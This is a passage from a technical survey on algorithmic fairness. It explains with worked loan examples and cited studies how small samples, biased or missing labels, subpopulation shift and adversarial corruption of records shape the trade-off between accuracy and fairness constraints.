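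The point about consent is reasonable for interviews and medical tests, but weaker for someone who needs a loan and can't refuse a lender's questions without risking it. Collecting the data from everyone spreads the burden more fairly but makes the remedy less effective. If both groups take the second test and it works equally well for both, group 1's predictions improve too, and the difference in Chernoff information doesn't change. The accuracy group 0 loses under equal opportunity then falls only from 2.4 points to 2.1.

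Cooper and Abrams suggest that researchers treat surveillance as an explicit constraint and ask how much of it greater fairness would justify. The answer might be none, or enough to collect a few high-quality features. Researchers can use Theorem 3 to help choose them, since it identifies features that would add nothing and that nobody should have to provide.

Thin credit files are harder to fix by asking questions, because they lack a borrowing history. Blattner and Nelson note that people refused credit today will have less information in their files when they next apply.

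## Too few examples of one group

Even if a lender's features are equally predictive for everyone, its predictions can be less accurate for a group with few past cases. Estimates from a few cases are unreliable, and a single model fitted to everyone mostly fits the majority.

Suppose applicants with a certain set of features repay 60 percent of the time in both groups, so the most accurate decision is to approve them. A lender that has seen 250 such applicants in group A will almost certainly find that most of them repaid. If it has seen only 25 in group B, there is a 15 percent chance that most of them defaulted, and a lender relying on that sample would then refuse all such applicants in group B. Since refusing them is wrong 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for approving them, the small sample raises their expected error rate from 40 to 43 percent.

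A model can also be less accurate for the smaller group because the larger group counts for more of the total error. Suppose credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the people who repay are those above 50 in group A and those above 60 in group B. A lender has records of 900 people from group A and 100 from group B. If it uses one cut-off for everybody, it makes the fewest errors by setting it at 50. It is then right about all of group A and wrong about 10 percent of group B. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would lead to the same cut-off. To avoid these errors, the lender needs a cut-off for each group, or a feature that explains why the groups differ.

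### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts. To understand these parts, one can imagine training the same kind of model on many samples of the same size and letting the resulting models vote on each person.

- Noise is the error that even the Bayes-optimal classifier makes.
- Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error from cases where the majority vote differs from the Bayes-optimal decision.
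- Variance is the error from individual models departing from the majority vote.

Writing N, B and V for a group's average noise, bias and variance, the gap in error rates is

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

The averages for noise and variance are weighted because a model that disagrees with a wrong majority vote corrects an error instead of adding one. The same decomposition works for false positive and false negative rates.

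More examples reduce variance, which is the problem in the case of the 25 applicants. They don't reduce the bias of the single cut-off unless the lender also switches to a more flexible model. They also can't reduce noise, which is the problem with the exam that separated one group poorly. Reducing noise requires better features.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag also proved that if noise differs between groups, closing the gap requires either more information or more bias or variance than the Bayes-optimal classifier has. In that case, fairness does reduce accuracy. But they argue that trading accuracy for fairness makes sense only when the model is already close to the Bayes-optimal classifier and nobody can measure anything else. A developer with a small sample may give up accuracy to close a gap that more data would have closed.

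The three differences can have opposite signs, so removing one can widen the gap. It is also hard to tell in practice how large each one is. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that researchers often can't estimate noise or bias directly, because both are defined by comparison with a Bayes-optimal classifier that nobody has.

### What happened as the samples grew

Chen, Johansson and Sontag got around part of this problem by training models on larger and larger samples and fitting a curve to each group's errors:

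error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of examples. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and δ is the noise and bias that remain.

On the Adult dataset, with random forests (models that combine many decision trees), the gap between men and women in false negative rates fell by 40 percent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Based on the fitted curves, it would be about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. The gap in false positive rates was already 7.8 points with the available training data and would be about 8 with unlimited data, so more people from the same census probably wouldn't narrow it. One estimate of the noise was 10 to 19 percent for men and 4 to 7 percent for women, so part of the difference seems to arise because men's incomes are harder to predict.

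Better features might especially help women who are managers or executives. In those jobs, the model missed 41 percent of the high-earning women but only 16 percent of the high-earning men, compared with 54 and 46 percent in other occupations. Chen, Johansson and Sontag suggest that the features may predict managers' pay better for men, in which case more detailed job categories could narrow the gap.

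In a second test, a model predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from clinical notes. It was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 percent of the sample, even though 71 percent of the patients were white. Some gaps in accuracy between ethnic groups shrank with more data. In a third test, on book reviews, errors were larger for female authors, and the curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap.

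These limits are extrapolations, and δ is hard to estimate precisely from a finite sample. But the 40 percent fall on Adult was measured, and it came with lower error rates for both sexes.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag tried training a separate model for each group, but error rates rose in both groups because each model had fewer examples and could not learn from the other group's data.

### Training on one mix of people and deciding about another

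So far, the test data have contained the same proportion of each group as the training data. "Subpopulation shift" means that the proportions differ between the training data and the population where the model is used, while the distribution within each group stays the same. For example, a hospital might train a model on records mostly from white patients and then use it in a city where half the patients are white.

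Suppose an ordinary model trained on 90 percent group A is wrong about 10 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, and that a model trained to satisfy accuracy parity is wrong about 16 percent of each. Which one makes fewer errors depends on who turns up:

| Group A's share of the population | Errors, ordinary model | Errors, accuracy parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% | 16% |
| 70% | 16% | 16% |
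| 50% | 20% | 16% |

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, give a formula for the break-even point. Write R_A and R_B for the ordinary model's error rates and R for the fair model's common rate. The fairness constraint raises accuracy if group A's share of the population is below

(R_B − R) / (R_B − R_A)

which is 14/20, or 70 percent, in this example. If group B is only slightly underrepresented in training, the constraint usually lowers accuracy as it would without any shift.

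They also worked out when the constraint leads to the most accurate classifier for the new population. That classifier must be fair, or the constraint would rule it out. For accuracy parity, this condition is enough. A model with equal error rates across groups has the same overall error rate in any mix of them, so the most accurate fair model on the training mix is also the most accurate fair model on every other mix.

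Under equalized odds, overall error depends on the share of people with positive labels, but not on the mix of groups within each label. The training data can therefore have the wrong mix of groups within each label, as long as the overall share of positives is right. If that share is wrong too, enforcing equalized odds can make predictions worse, even where the best classifier is fair.

In a simulation that met these conditions, the fair model's accuracy on a balanced population hardly changed as the minority's share of the training data fell from 50 to 2 percent. At 2 percent, the ordinary model misclassified nearly everyone in the minority with a negative label, and its accuracy was about 75 percent.

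Maity and colleagues divided COMPAS defendants into four groups by race and sex and trained logistic regressions with a strict or a loose requirement of equalized odds. The stricter model was less accurate on a test set with the original mix of groups (66.0 versus 66.8 percent), but more accurate on one with equal numbers from each group (65.2 versus 63.4 percent). Results on the Adult dataset followed the same pattern.

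Courts don't see equal numbers of men and women of each race, so the balanced test doesn't show that a fairer model would be more accurate in Broward County. The test is relevant when the training data misrepresent the people the model will be used on. A developer who knows the right proportions could also weight the training cases to match them, without a fairness constraint.

### Removing examples and flipping labels

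Ceccon and colleagues tested how much it matters when a group is missing from the training data. They used seven datasets and divided the people in one of them, Adult, first by sex and then by marital status, which gave eight comparisons. In one set of experiments they removed 20, 80 or 100 percent of the disadvantaged group. In another they changed the same percentages of that group's positive labels to negative. They altered only the training and tuning data, not the test sets, and repeated each experiment ten times.

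The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the two groups, in percentage points. The models are logistic regression for the tabular data and neural networks for the two medical image datasets (NIH and Fitzpatrick17k).

| Dataset | Unchanged | 80% removed | All removed | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 52 | 55 |
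| Adult, marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 62 | 63 |
| COMPAS | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 62 | 67 |
| Folktables | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| German Credit | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| NIH | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 21 | 28 |

Removing the whole group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight comparisons, while flipping all of its positive labels did so in six. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the literature overemphasises underrepresentation and that biased labels matter more.

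The clearest exception is women in Adult. Removing every woman from the training data cut the share of high-earning women that the logistic regression identified from 53 to 41 percent, and the share that a random forest identified from 54 to 34 percent. Removing only 80 percent of the women made almost no difference, apparently because Adult has tens of thousands of people, so well over a thousand women would have remained. Flipping the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women widened the logistic regression's gap as much as removing all the women did.

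Removal raised the true positive rate for unmarried people in the Adult dataset from 29 to 37 percent, probably because the model no longer learned that unmarried people seldom have high incomes.

The gap can shrink even as the model gets worse. When all the positive labels of Black defendants in COMPAS were flipped, the gap shrank slightly, but the average of the model's success rates on positive and negative cases fell from 67 to 55 percent, close to guessing. Race is hard to predict from the features in COMPAS, so the model couldn't apply what it learned from the false labels only to Black defendants. In Adult, Crime and NIH, group membership is easy to predict from the other data, and the false labels mainly harmed the group that had them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that outline objects in images.

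Ceccon and colleagues' most surprising claim is that, once a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, it can be better to leave the group out of training altogether. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons:

| Dataset | Change in gap from leaving the group out, with 20% flipped | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, sex | −1 | 8 |
| Adult, marital status | −13 | 6 |
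| COMPAS | +2 | 4 |
| Crime | −11 | 17 |
| Folktables | −1 | 6 |
| German Credit | −9 | 17 |
| NIH | +3 | 3 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | −5 | 8 |

The claim may be true, but the evidence for it is weak. Only the figure for marital status is clearly larger than its standard deviation, and leaving out unmarried people narrowed that gap by 7 points even when the labels were unchanged.

The main comparison also has limits. Flipping 20 percent of the labels is not equivalent to removing 20 percent of the people, so it is hard to say how much worse one is than the other. Some of the test sets are tiny. The German Credit test set has only about 11 good risks aged 25 or under, so one changed prediction moves their true positive rate by 9 points. The test sets are unbiased only in the sense that Ceccon and colleagues did not alter them, so they may contain any errors in the original records.

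Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their results as a reason to stop including people. If good data on a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend using those data to test models before using them to train models.

### When groups resemble each other

A group may need few examples of its own if the same features predict the outcome the same way for everyone. *Representation Matters* (2021) allows for this by modelling a group's error as a function of both the number of examples from that group and the total number of examples.

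Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict which groups need examples of their own. They took models already trained on a general sample and trained them further on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 percent. A model for chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not this further training included any. A model for skin images was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source if the further training included none of them. Groups that were rare in the original data, or on which the model initially performed poorly, did not reliably gain more from a larger share.

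A better predictor was how differently a model represented the two groups internally, comparing people with the same label. Alloula and colleagues measured this with total variation distance, which is 0 when the representations have identical distributions and 1 when they don't overlap. If the distance is at most ε, changing the mix of groups in the further training can change accuracy on either group by no more than

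2ε + the change in overall accuracy

One example is a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. It treats red and green digits alike, so it can learn from one colour and work on the other. But a model trained on few digits under 5 does badly on them, because it has to recognise a digit to classify it as odd or even.

With two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by procedure type or X-ray angle raised average accuracy across the groups by two or three points. These results support Ceccon and colleagues' finding and suggest that it arises because the patterns a model uses often differ less between demographic groups than between kinds of image.

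Most of these experiments adjusted only a model's last layer. When Alloula and colleagues trained whole models, a group's share of the training data mattered up to ten times as much. Their groups were also broad, so a model that doesn't need a particular share of non-white patients may still need examples from some of the ethnic groups within that category.

### Levelling down

If a model is less accurate for one group because of variance, a developer can close the gap by getting more data or by making the model worse for the other group. The second option is called levelling down when it benefits no one else. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found an extreme form that left both groups worse off.

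Their explanation uses the same decomposition. A large image classifier can fit its training labels almost perfectly, so its bias is close to zero. Noise is also zero in their analysis, because each image has just one label and no conflicting ones. Almost the whole gap on new images is therefore a difference in variance:

gap ≈ |V_A − V_B|

Most fairness methods work on the training data. A model that makes no errors there already satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, so the methods have nothing to correct. They can still narrow the gap between groups on new images by making the model generally worse, since a classifier that guesses at random satisfies both criteria.

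Zietlow and colleagues tested existing fairness methods on celebrity photographs, averaging over 13 attributes. Every method lowered accuracy for both men and women, and all but one lowered true positive rates. Reporting only overall accuracy and the gap between men and women would have made this look like a trade-off.

They then tried to reduce variance by blending similar faces with the same label to make extra training images. With 10,000 real images, this raised the model's accuracy from 85.7 to 85.9 percent for the sex it classified less accurately, and from 89.4 to 89.6 percent overall. But the gap in true positive rates grew from 23 to 25 points, so the model was less fair by the usual measure. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by their accuracy on the group they classify least accurately, and collecting more data about that group.

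The extra images did not remove every trade-off. When Zietlow and colleagues also split each sex by the true label and used 160,000 images, the lowest accuracy among the four groups rose from 61.7 to 68.1 percent, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to levelling down on moral grounds. They imagine a system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white ones. A hospital could flag more of the uncertain cases among Black patients, which would catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms. If a gap remained, the hospital could close it by marking some white patients as low risk. That would satisfy equal opportunity, but more white patients would have undetected cancer and no Black patient would be better off.

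This happens because equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates but sets no level for them, and the most accurate way to equalise them usually lowers one group's rate. In the loan example with four risk levels, equalising the rates this way left accuracy at 81.6 percent. To raise group B's rate to group A's original 86 percent instead, the lender would have to approve another 330 people in group B, of whom 267 would default, and accuracy would fall to 74.8 percent.

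Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group, such as the share of cancers a system must detect, and not lowering any group's rate just to make the rates equal. They ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found that both closed gaps partly by lowering the better-off group's rates. Reports that give only the difference between groups don't show whether a group's rate fell.

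Mittelstadt and colleagues' argument is strongest in medicine, where detecting cancer in one patient needn't prevent anyone from detecting it in another. It is weaker when places are limited. A court that must detain exactly 30 percent of defendants can't detain fewer people from one group without detaining more from another. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize only losses that don't help the worse-off group.

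*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) found levelling down outside computer vision when it tested several interventions on four prediction tasks from American census data. Setting separate thresholds to satisfy equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. When accuracy was measured with positive and negative cases weighted equally, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-served group. When this method narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy stayed within one point of the original only 1.7 percent of the time.

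Advertising platforms face the same problem when they try to show job or housing ads equally often to different groups. In simulations, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a parity requirement could leave some users seeing fewer of these ads without any group seeing more, especially when other advertisers were competing for the same users. Requiring the platform to keep the total number of these ads constant prevented this. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that a system Meta built to comply with a legal settlement reduced the disparities measured under the settlement, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement doesn't require Meta to prevent that drop.

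## How biased labels create a measured cost

In the loan population, demographic parity lowered accuracy from 100 to 90 percent when the lender could predict every recorded outcome. Suppose, however, that 200 people in group B who were recorded as defaulters actually repaid. Then 500 people in each group repaid, but the recorded base rates are still 50 and 30 percent, and the lender's test results are the same as before.

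| Whom the lender approves | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All recorded repayers: 500 in A, 300 in B | 100% | 90% |
| All true repayers: 500 in each group | 90% | 100% |
| All recorded repayers, plus 200 recorded defaulters in B picked at random | 90% | about 86% |
| 300 recorded repayers in each group | 90% | 80% |

The model that fits the biased records perfectly turns away 200 good payers. When the records were right, approving 500 people in each group meant making 200 bad loans, but here the lender can do it without making any. Parity lowers measured accuracy by 10 points in both cases, even though the fairer decisions are also better when the records are biased.

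The last three rows of the table all satisfy demographic parity and score 90 percent on the records, so parity helps only if the lender approves the right people. Favier, Calders and colleagues make this point in *How to be fair?* (2024) about an American health care algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their health. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. Balancing the labels between the groups would correct this only if it changed the labels of the right patients.

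### What a model learns from mislabelled people

A lender has some chance of finding the right people if they look like other good payers. Let η be the true probability that an applicant repays, and ν (nu) the share of a group's true repayers whom the records list as defaulters. Suppose also that these mistakes affect repayers at random, whatever their features. An applicant then appears as a repayer only by repaying and escaping the mistake, so the model learns

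recorded probability = (1 − ν)η

In the loan population, ν is 200/500, or 0.4. An applicant in group B with η = 0.8 has a recorded probability of 0.48, just below one half, so the lender refuses someone who would very probably repay. In effect, the lender requires a true probability of 1/(2 × 0.6), or about 0.83, from group B but only 0.5 from group A. Once ν exceeds one half, the lender refuses everyone in group B.

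An applicant who is certain to repay still has only a 0.6 probability of being recorded as repaying. If the features identified every true repayer, an ordinary model would still approve all 500 in group B, so demographic parity would not reduce accuracy even when measured against the faulty records. Random errors at this rate cause harm only when the features don't identify every true repayer. For a model to fit the faulty records perfectly, as in the first row of the table, the features must also identify which applicants' records are wrong. A postcode could do this if an earlier lender had redlined a district.

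Suppose the features are imperfect and each group has 500 applicants with η = 0.8 and 500 with η = 0.2. Half of each group truly repays. With ν = 0.4, the recorded probabilities in group B fall to 0.48 and 0.12, which again gives 300 recorded repayers. The most accurate model on the records approves the better half of group A and nobody in group B. Its predictions match 75 percent of the records but only 65 percent of the true outcomes. If the lender approves the better half of both groups instead, accuracy on the records falls by one point to 74 percent, while true accuracy rises by 15 points to 80 percent.

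### Random errors and missing people

Label bias runs against one group. Random label noise affects positive and negative labels alike. If a share ε of all labels in a group are reversed, whatever the outcome, the recorded probability is

(1 − 2ε)η + ε

This noise moves every probability towards one half but never past it (as long as ε is below one half), so with enough data the most accurate decisions stay the same. The noise still lowers measured accuracy, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong.

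Selection bias leaves the labels alone but changes who is in the dataset. Favier and colleagues show that it multiplies the odds of a positive label:

recorded odds = δ × η/(1 − η)

Here δ is the share of the group's repayers who appear in the data, divided by the share of its defaulters who do. The table compares the three faults.

| Fault in the group's records | Recorded probability when η = 0.8 | When η = 0.2 |
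| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 40% of repayers listed as defaulters | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 20% of all labels reversed at random | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 40% of repayers missing | 0.71 | 0.13 |

Mislabelling repayers as defaulters does more damage than leaving the same number out of the data, because each mistake removes a positive example and adds a negative one. The lender would refuse applicants with η = 0.8 only if more than 75 percent of the repayers were missing, but mislabelling 38 percent is enough. If people are missing at the same rate whatever their outcome, δ is 1 and the probabilities don't change. This helps explain why Ceccon and colleagues found that removing people usually did less harm than flipping their labels.

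Label bias and selection bias often occur together. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, give the example of a university that wants to admit students by their potential. It sees only their grades, which discrimination may have lowered for some groups, and it sees them only for students it admitted. Similarly, a lender can't easily discover that it was wrong to refuse someone, because that person never gets the chance to repay. The paper cites work showing that such decision-makers should give every applicant some chance of approval, so that they keep learning about the people they would otherwise turn away.

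Favier and colleagues suspect selection bias in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Much of the data behind its model came from citizens' tips. If people were quicker to report foreigners than Dutch nationals for the same offence, fraud by foreigners would be overrepresented in the data.

### When equal opportunity recovers the best classifier

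A lender who knew ν could correct the recorded probabilities by dividing them by 1 − ν. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether a fairness constraint could correct for the bias when the lender doesn't know how the records are biased.

Their model generalises the example with two halves. Group B makes up a share r of the population. Each group has its own best rule, but the two rules approve the same share of their groups and have the same error rate, e. The errors are spread evenly, so everyone the best rule approves has a probability of 1 − e of a truly positive outcome, and everyone it refuses has a probability of e. The groups therefore have equal true base rates.

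The records of group A are accurate. In group B, each truly positive example stays in the data with probability β₊ and each truly negative one with probability β₋. A share ν of the remaining positives is then recorded as negative. The lender has unlimited biased data and looks for the classifier that fits it best while satisfying equal opportunity on that same data.

Blum and Stangl proved that this classifier is the truly best one, for both groups, if

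(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − eβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)β₋ − e(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first step of the proof is to check that the constraint allows the best classifier. Mislabelling and omission affect group B's positives at random, so the best rule approves the same share of recorded positives as of true ones. In the example with ν = 0.4, the rule approves 400 of the 500 true repayers in group B and 240 of the 300 recorded ones. Both are 80 percent, the same as in group A.

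Blum and Stangl then show that any other rule satisfying the constraint can be changed, without raising its error on the records, until its only difference from the best rule is that it either refuses some people whom the best rule approves or approves some whom the best rule refuses, in the same proportion in both groups. The error on the records changes linearly with the size of this difference, so it is lowest at one of the extremes. This leaves three candidates: the best rule, refusing everyone and approving everyone. The first condition ensures that the best rule has a lower error on the records than refusing everyone, and the second that it has a lower error than approving everyone.

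Equal opportunity works by tying group B's treatment to group A's accurate labels. An unconstrained lender can refuse everyone in group B with little loss of measured accuracy. Under equal opportunity, it would also have to refuse everyone in group A, which would produce many recorded errors.

The correction is most reliable when group B is small. If group B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, both conditions hold unless all of group B's positives are mislabelled or missing. With groups of equal size and e = 0.2, the constraint works as long as ν is below 0.75. If ν is 0.8, refusing all 2,000 applicants matches 70 percent of the records while the best rule matches 68 percent, so the constrained lender refuses everybody.

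### The same constraint with different faults

How much a fairness constraint lowers accuracy on the records, and whether it also lowers true accuracy, depends on what is wrong with the data. The next table uses the same two groups of 1,000, half with η = 0.8 and half with η = 0.2. Each cell gives accuracy on the records, then true accuracy. Only group B's data has faults.

| Fault in group B's records | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
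| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |
| 40% of repayers listed as defaulters | 75%, 65% | 74%, 80% | 74%, 80% |
| 20% of all labels reversed at random | 74%, 80% | 72%, 78% | 74%, 80% |
| 80% of repayers missing | 81%, 65% | 80%, 80% | 73%, 76% |

With random noise in one group, equal opportunity does real harm. The unconstrained lender already approves the right people and truly approves 80 percent of repayers in each group. But some of group B's recorded repayers are really defaulters, whom the lender mostly refuses. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) give a formula for the distortion:

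recorded true positive rate = s × true positive rate + (1 − s) × false positive rate

where s is the share of recorded repayers who really repaid. In group B this is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20, or 68 percent. To remove a gap of 12 points that exists only in the records, the lender turns away 75 good applicants in group A. Equal opportunity is therefore a reliable guide only if few of the recorded positives are false. It can mislead in the same way if past decision-makers marked up unqualified members of a favoured group.

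Demographic parity doesn't recover the best rule when people are missing from the data. If four fifths of group B's repayers are missing, the better half of the group makes up only 30 percent of its records. The best rule therefore approves 30 percent of the recorded applicants in group B and 50 percent in group A, which breaks the constraint. To reach 50 percent in group B, the lender also approves some of the riskier applicants. The lender still does better than with no constraint. Favier and colleagues prove a more general version. If selection works against one group and not the other, even the probabilities from a world with equal base rates will show a gap between the groups on the selected data, unless the features are uninformative about the outcome.

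Blum and Stangl are too pessimistic when they call demographic parity inadequate against mislabelling. Changing labels doesn't change who is in the data, so a rule that approves equal shares of both groups still does so. When nobody is missing from the data, Sharma and Deshpande's condition for demographic parity is the same as Blum and Stangl's condition for equal opportunity. They also give a condition for parity when people are missing, but they derive it from approval rates in the full population, which a lender with incomplete records can't see.

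Equalized odds recovers the best rule when positives are missing, under the same conditions as equal opportunity, but not when they are mislabelled. In the example with ν = 0.4, the best rule approves 260 of the 700 recorded defaulters in group B, or 37 percent, compared with 20 percent in group A. Most of those 260 are in fact good payers. To match the two rates, the lender would refuse 29 of the better applicants in group A and approve 114 of the riskier ones, which would lower true accuracy from 80 percent to about 76 percent.

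Reweighting the records can also work without any fairness constraint. Blum and Stangl give group B's recorded positives more weight until they make up the same share of the group as in group A. In the example, each would count 7/3 times, and the lender would then approve the better half of both groups. The method fails when two faults in the records offset each other's effect on the share of positives. In one of Blum and Stangl's cases, a quarter of group B is positive, but the records mislabel half of these people as negative and omit two thirds of the true negatives. A quarter of the remaining labels are still positive, so the method changes nothing, even though half of the people whom the best rule would approve are labeled negative.

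Researchers can study such faults one at a time by creating artificial data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* includes a generator for this purpose, and *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses a version of it. The generator separates bias in features from bias in labels, and faulty measurement from historical injustice. *ProbLog4Fairness* notes that faulty measurement and historical injustice are mathematically equivalent when they affect labels, so it represents both with a single parameter.

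The distinction affects a lender's profits. If a clerk wrongly recorded some borrowers as defaulters, lending to similar people is profitable. It is not profitable if the borrowers really defaulted because past discrimination had left them with less money.

### How far the recovery extends

Blum and Stangl's result relies on strong assumptions, including equal true base rates across groups. They acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but point to evidence that for some crimes, arrest rates differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates. If true base rates differ, the best rule may violate equal opportunity, and the constraint would exclude it.

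The mistakes must also be unrelated to people's features. In the table that opened this section, the features identify the people whose records are wrong. The model that fits those records approves every recorded repayer in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity while refusing 200 good payers. Imposing equal opportunity therefore doesn't change the model, which is Cooper and Abrams's objection to the constraint.

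Sharma and Deshpande relaxed some of the other assumptions. They showed that the best rule's errors needn't be spread evenly, as long as its error rate for every kind of applicant stays below a limit δ. The same two conditions, with δ in place of e, then guarantee recovery. The limit still excludes applicants whose chances of repaying are close to even, and real populations have many of them.

For populations that include such applicants, Sharma and Deshpande's guarantee covers only the clear cases. With δ = 0.3, for instance, it applies to people whose true probability is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, and only if the best rule for those people satisfies equal opportunity. A human might decide the remaining cases, but if most applicants fall between those values, the theorem applies to few of the lender's decisions.

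A further result covers lenders who can use only certain kinds of model. It assumes that the best of these models is robust, meaning that it stays the best when the probabilities are distorted by a small amount ε. If nobody is missing from the data, the constraint then recovers that model as long as ν is at most ε/r. With ε = 0.05, up to 25 percent of positives can be mislabelled when group B is a fifth of the population, but only 10 percent when the groups are equal in size.

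Bias can also build up when a lender trains each model on data distorted by earlier decisions, and Sharma and Deshpande find that a constraint may work for only a limited number of rounds. Suppose that in each round, 40 percent of the people in group B still recorded as repayers are relabelled as defaulters. After two rounds, 64 percent of true repayers are mislabelled, and equal opportunity still recovers the best rule in the example with two halves. After three rounds, 78 percent are mislabelled, which is above the limit of 75 percent, and the constrained lender refuses everyone.

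### Records that someone has tampered with

These theorems describe faults with a simple, known form. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) considers the worst possible faults instead. In its model, an adversary who knows the true population and the learning method can change anything in a randomly selected fraction α of the records, including people's features and groups.

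They constructed cases in which, at least half the time, every learning method ends up with a classifier that is both less accurate and less fair than the best one available. More data doesn't help. The adversary makes two different populations look identical, although each has a different best classifier, so any method must choose wrongly for one of them. When the corruption is small compared with the minority group, the extra gap in approval rates is at least

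α / (2 × minority share × majority share × (1 − α))

If the adversary controls 1 percent of the records and the groups are equal in size, the gap is 2 percentage points. If the minority is 5 percent of the population, the gap is almost 11 points, while accuracy may fall by only about 1 point. In other cases, the adversary can create a gap of 10 points for the same minority without reducing accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice it.

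These are worst cases, and they depend on limiting the lender to a short list of classifiers. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, showed that a lender can do much better by making some decisions at random. The lender follows a classifier most of the time and otherwise approves people with a fixed probability, so it can correct small gaps without switching to a much worse classifier.

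With this freedom, the accuracy lost under demographic parity is at most proportional to α, which is the best guarantee any method can give even without a fairness constraint. Under equal opportunity, the loss can grow with the square root of α, which is much larger than α when α is small. For equalized odds, Blum and colleagues found cases where even slight corruption causes a large loss. Equal opportunity is the most dependable of the three criteria when the records omit or mislabel a group's positives at random, but demographic parity better limits the accuracy lost to deliberate tampering.

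## Experiments that score models against better labels

If fairer models score as less accurate because the labels are biased, the accuracy gap should shrink or reverse when researchers train models on the biased labels and test them on better ones. Such tests are rare, because anyone with good labels for everybody would normally train on them. Most researchers who run these tests have either deliberately corrupted good data or found people for whom there is both a guess about the outcome and a record of what happened.

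### Artificial data with added bias

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) generated an artificial population in which both groups had the same base rate, and people with the same features had the same chance of a positive label. They then mislabelled or removed growing numbers of people, trained models on the damaged data, and tested them on both the damaged data and the original. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the model finds. On the original data, fairer models also had higher F1 scores.

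Favier and colleagues re-analysed these results and found that which methods worked depended on the kind of bias. When labels were wrong, a penalty for unequal approval rates brought models close to the fair population. When people were missing, the same penalty overshot, because the best rule doesn't approve equal shares of each group in an incomplete dataset. One version of the penalty avoided this by measuring approval rates on a separate sample with nobody missing. That sample needed no labels, so a lender could use its full list of applicants, including those it refused.

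The ordinary model's F1 score on the damaged data first fell and then rose as mislabelling increased. Once nearly everyone in a group has a negative label, a model can match the records using group alone. A good test score can therefore result from very biased records.

Favier and colleagues also ran their own experiment ten times on artificial data with equal base rates. The first two rows of the table come from Wick and colleagues' experiment, and the rest come mainly from Favier and colleagues' experiment.

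| Method | When labels are wrong | When people are missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for unequal approval rates in the biased data | Works | Overshoots |
| Same penalty, measured on a complete unlabelled sample | Works | Works |
| Adversarial training | Works best | Harms one group |
| Re-encoding features to hide group | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
| Adjusting each feature separately to remove group differences | Little affected | Little affected |
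| Reweighting training cases | Fails | Unclear |

The method that adjusts each feature separately may have done well only because the artificial features were unrelated to one another within each group and label. Reweighting did worse than Favier and colleagues expected when people were missing from the data, even though they had proved that it exactly reverses one form of selection bias. They suspect that their random forest responded too weakly to the weights. They also describe reweighting's results in Wick and colleagues' experiment inconsistently, saying both that it overshot and that it corrected the bias.

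Both experiments started with equal groups and then damaged the data, so demographic parity was the right answer by design. The results confirm that biased data can produce a trade-off that disappears on better data, as Blum and Stangl's theorem also implies. They can't show how often this happens outside a simulation.

### Whether mislabelling could explain a gap

Biased records sometimes contain enough information to test a claim about how they became biased. Favier and colleagues give an invented example with 63 men and 37 women:

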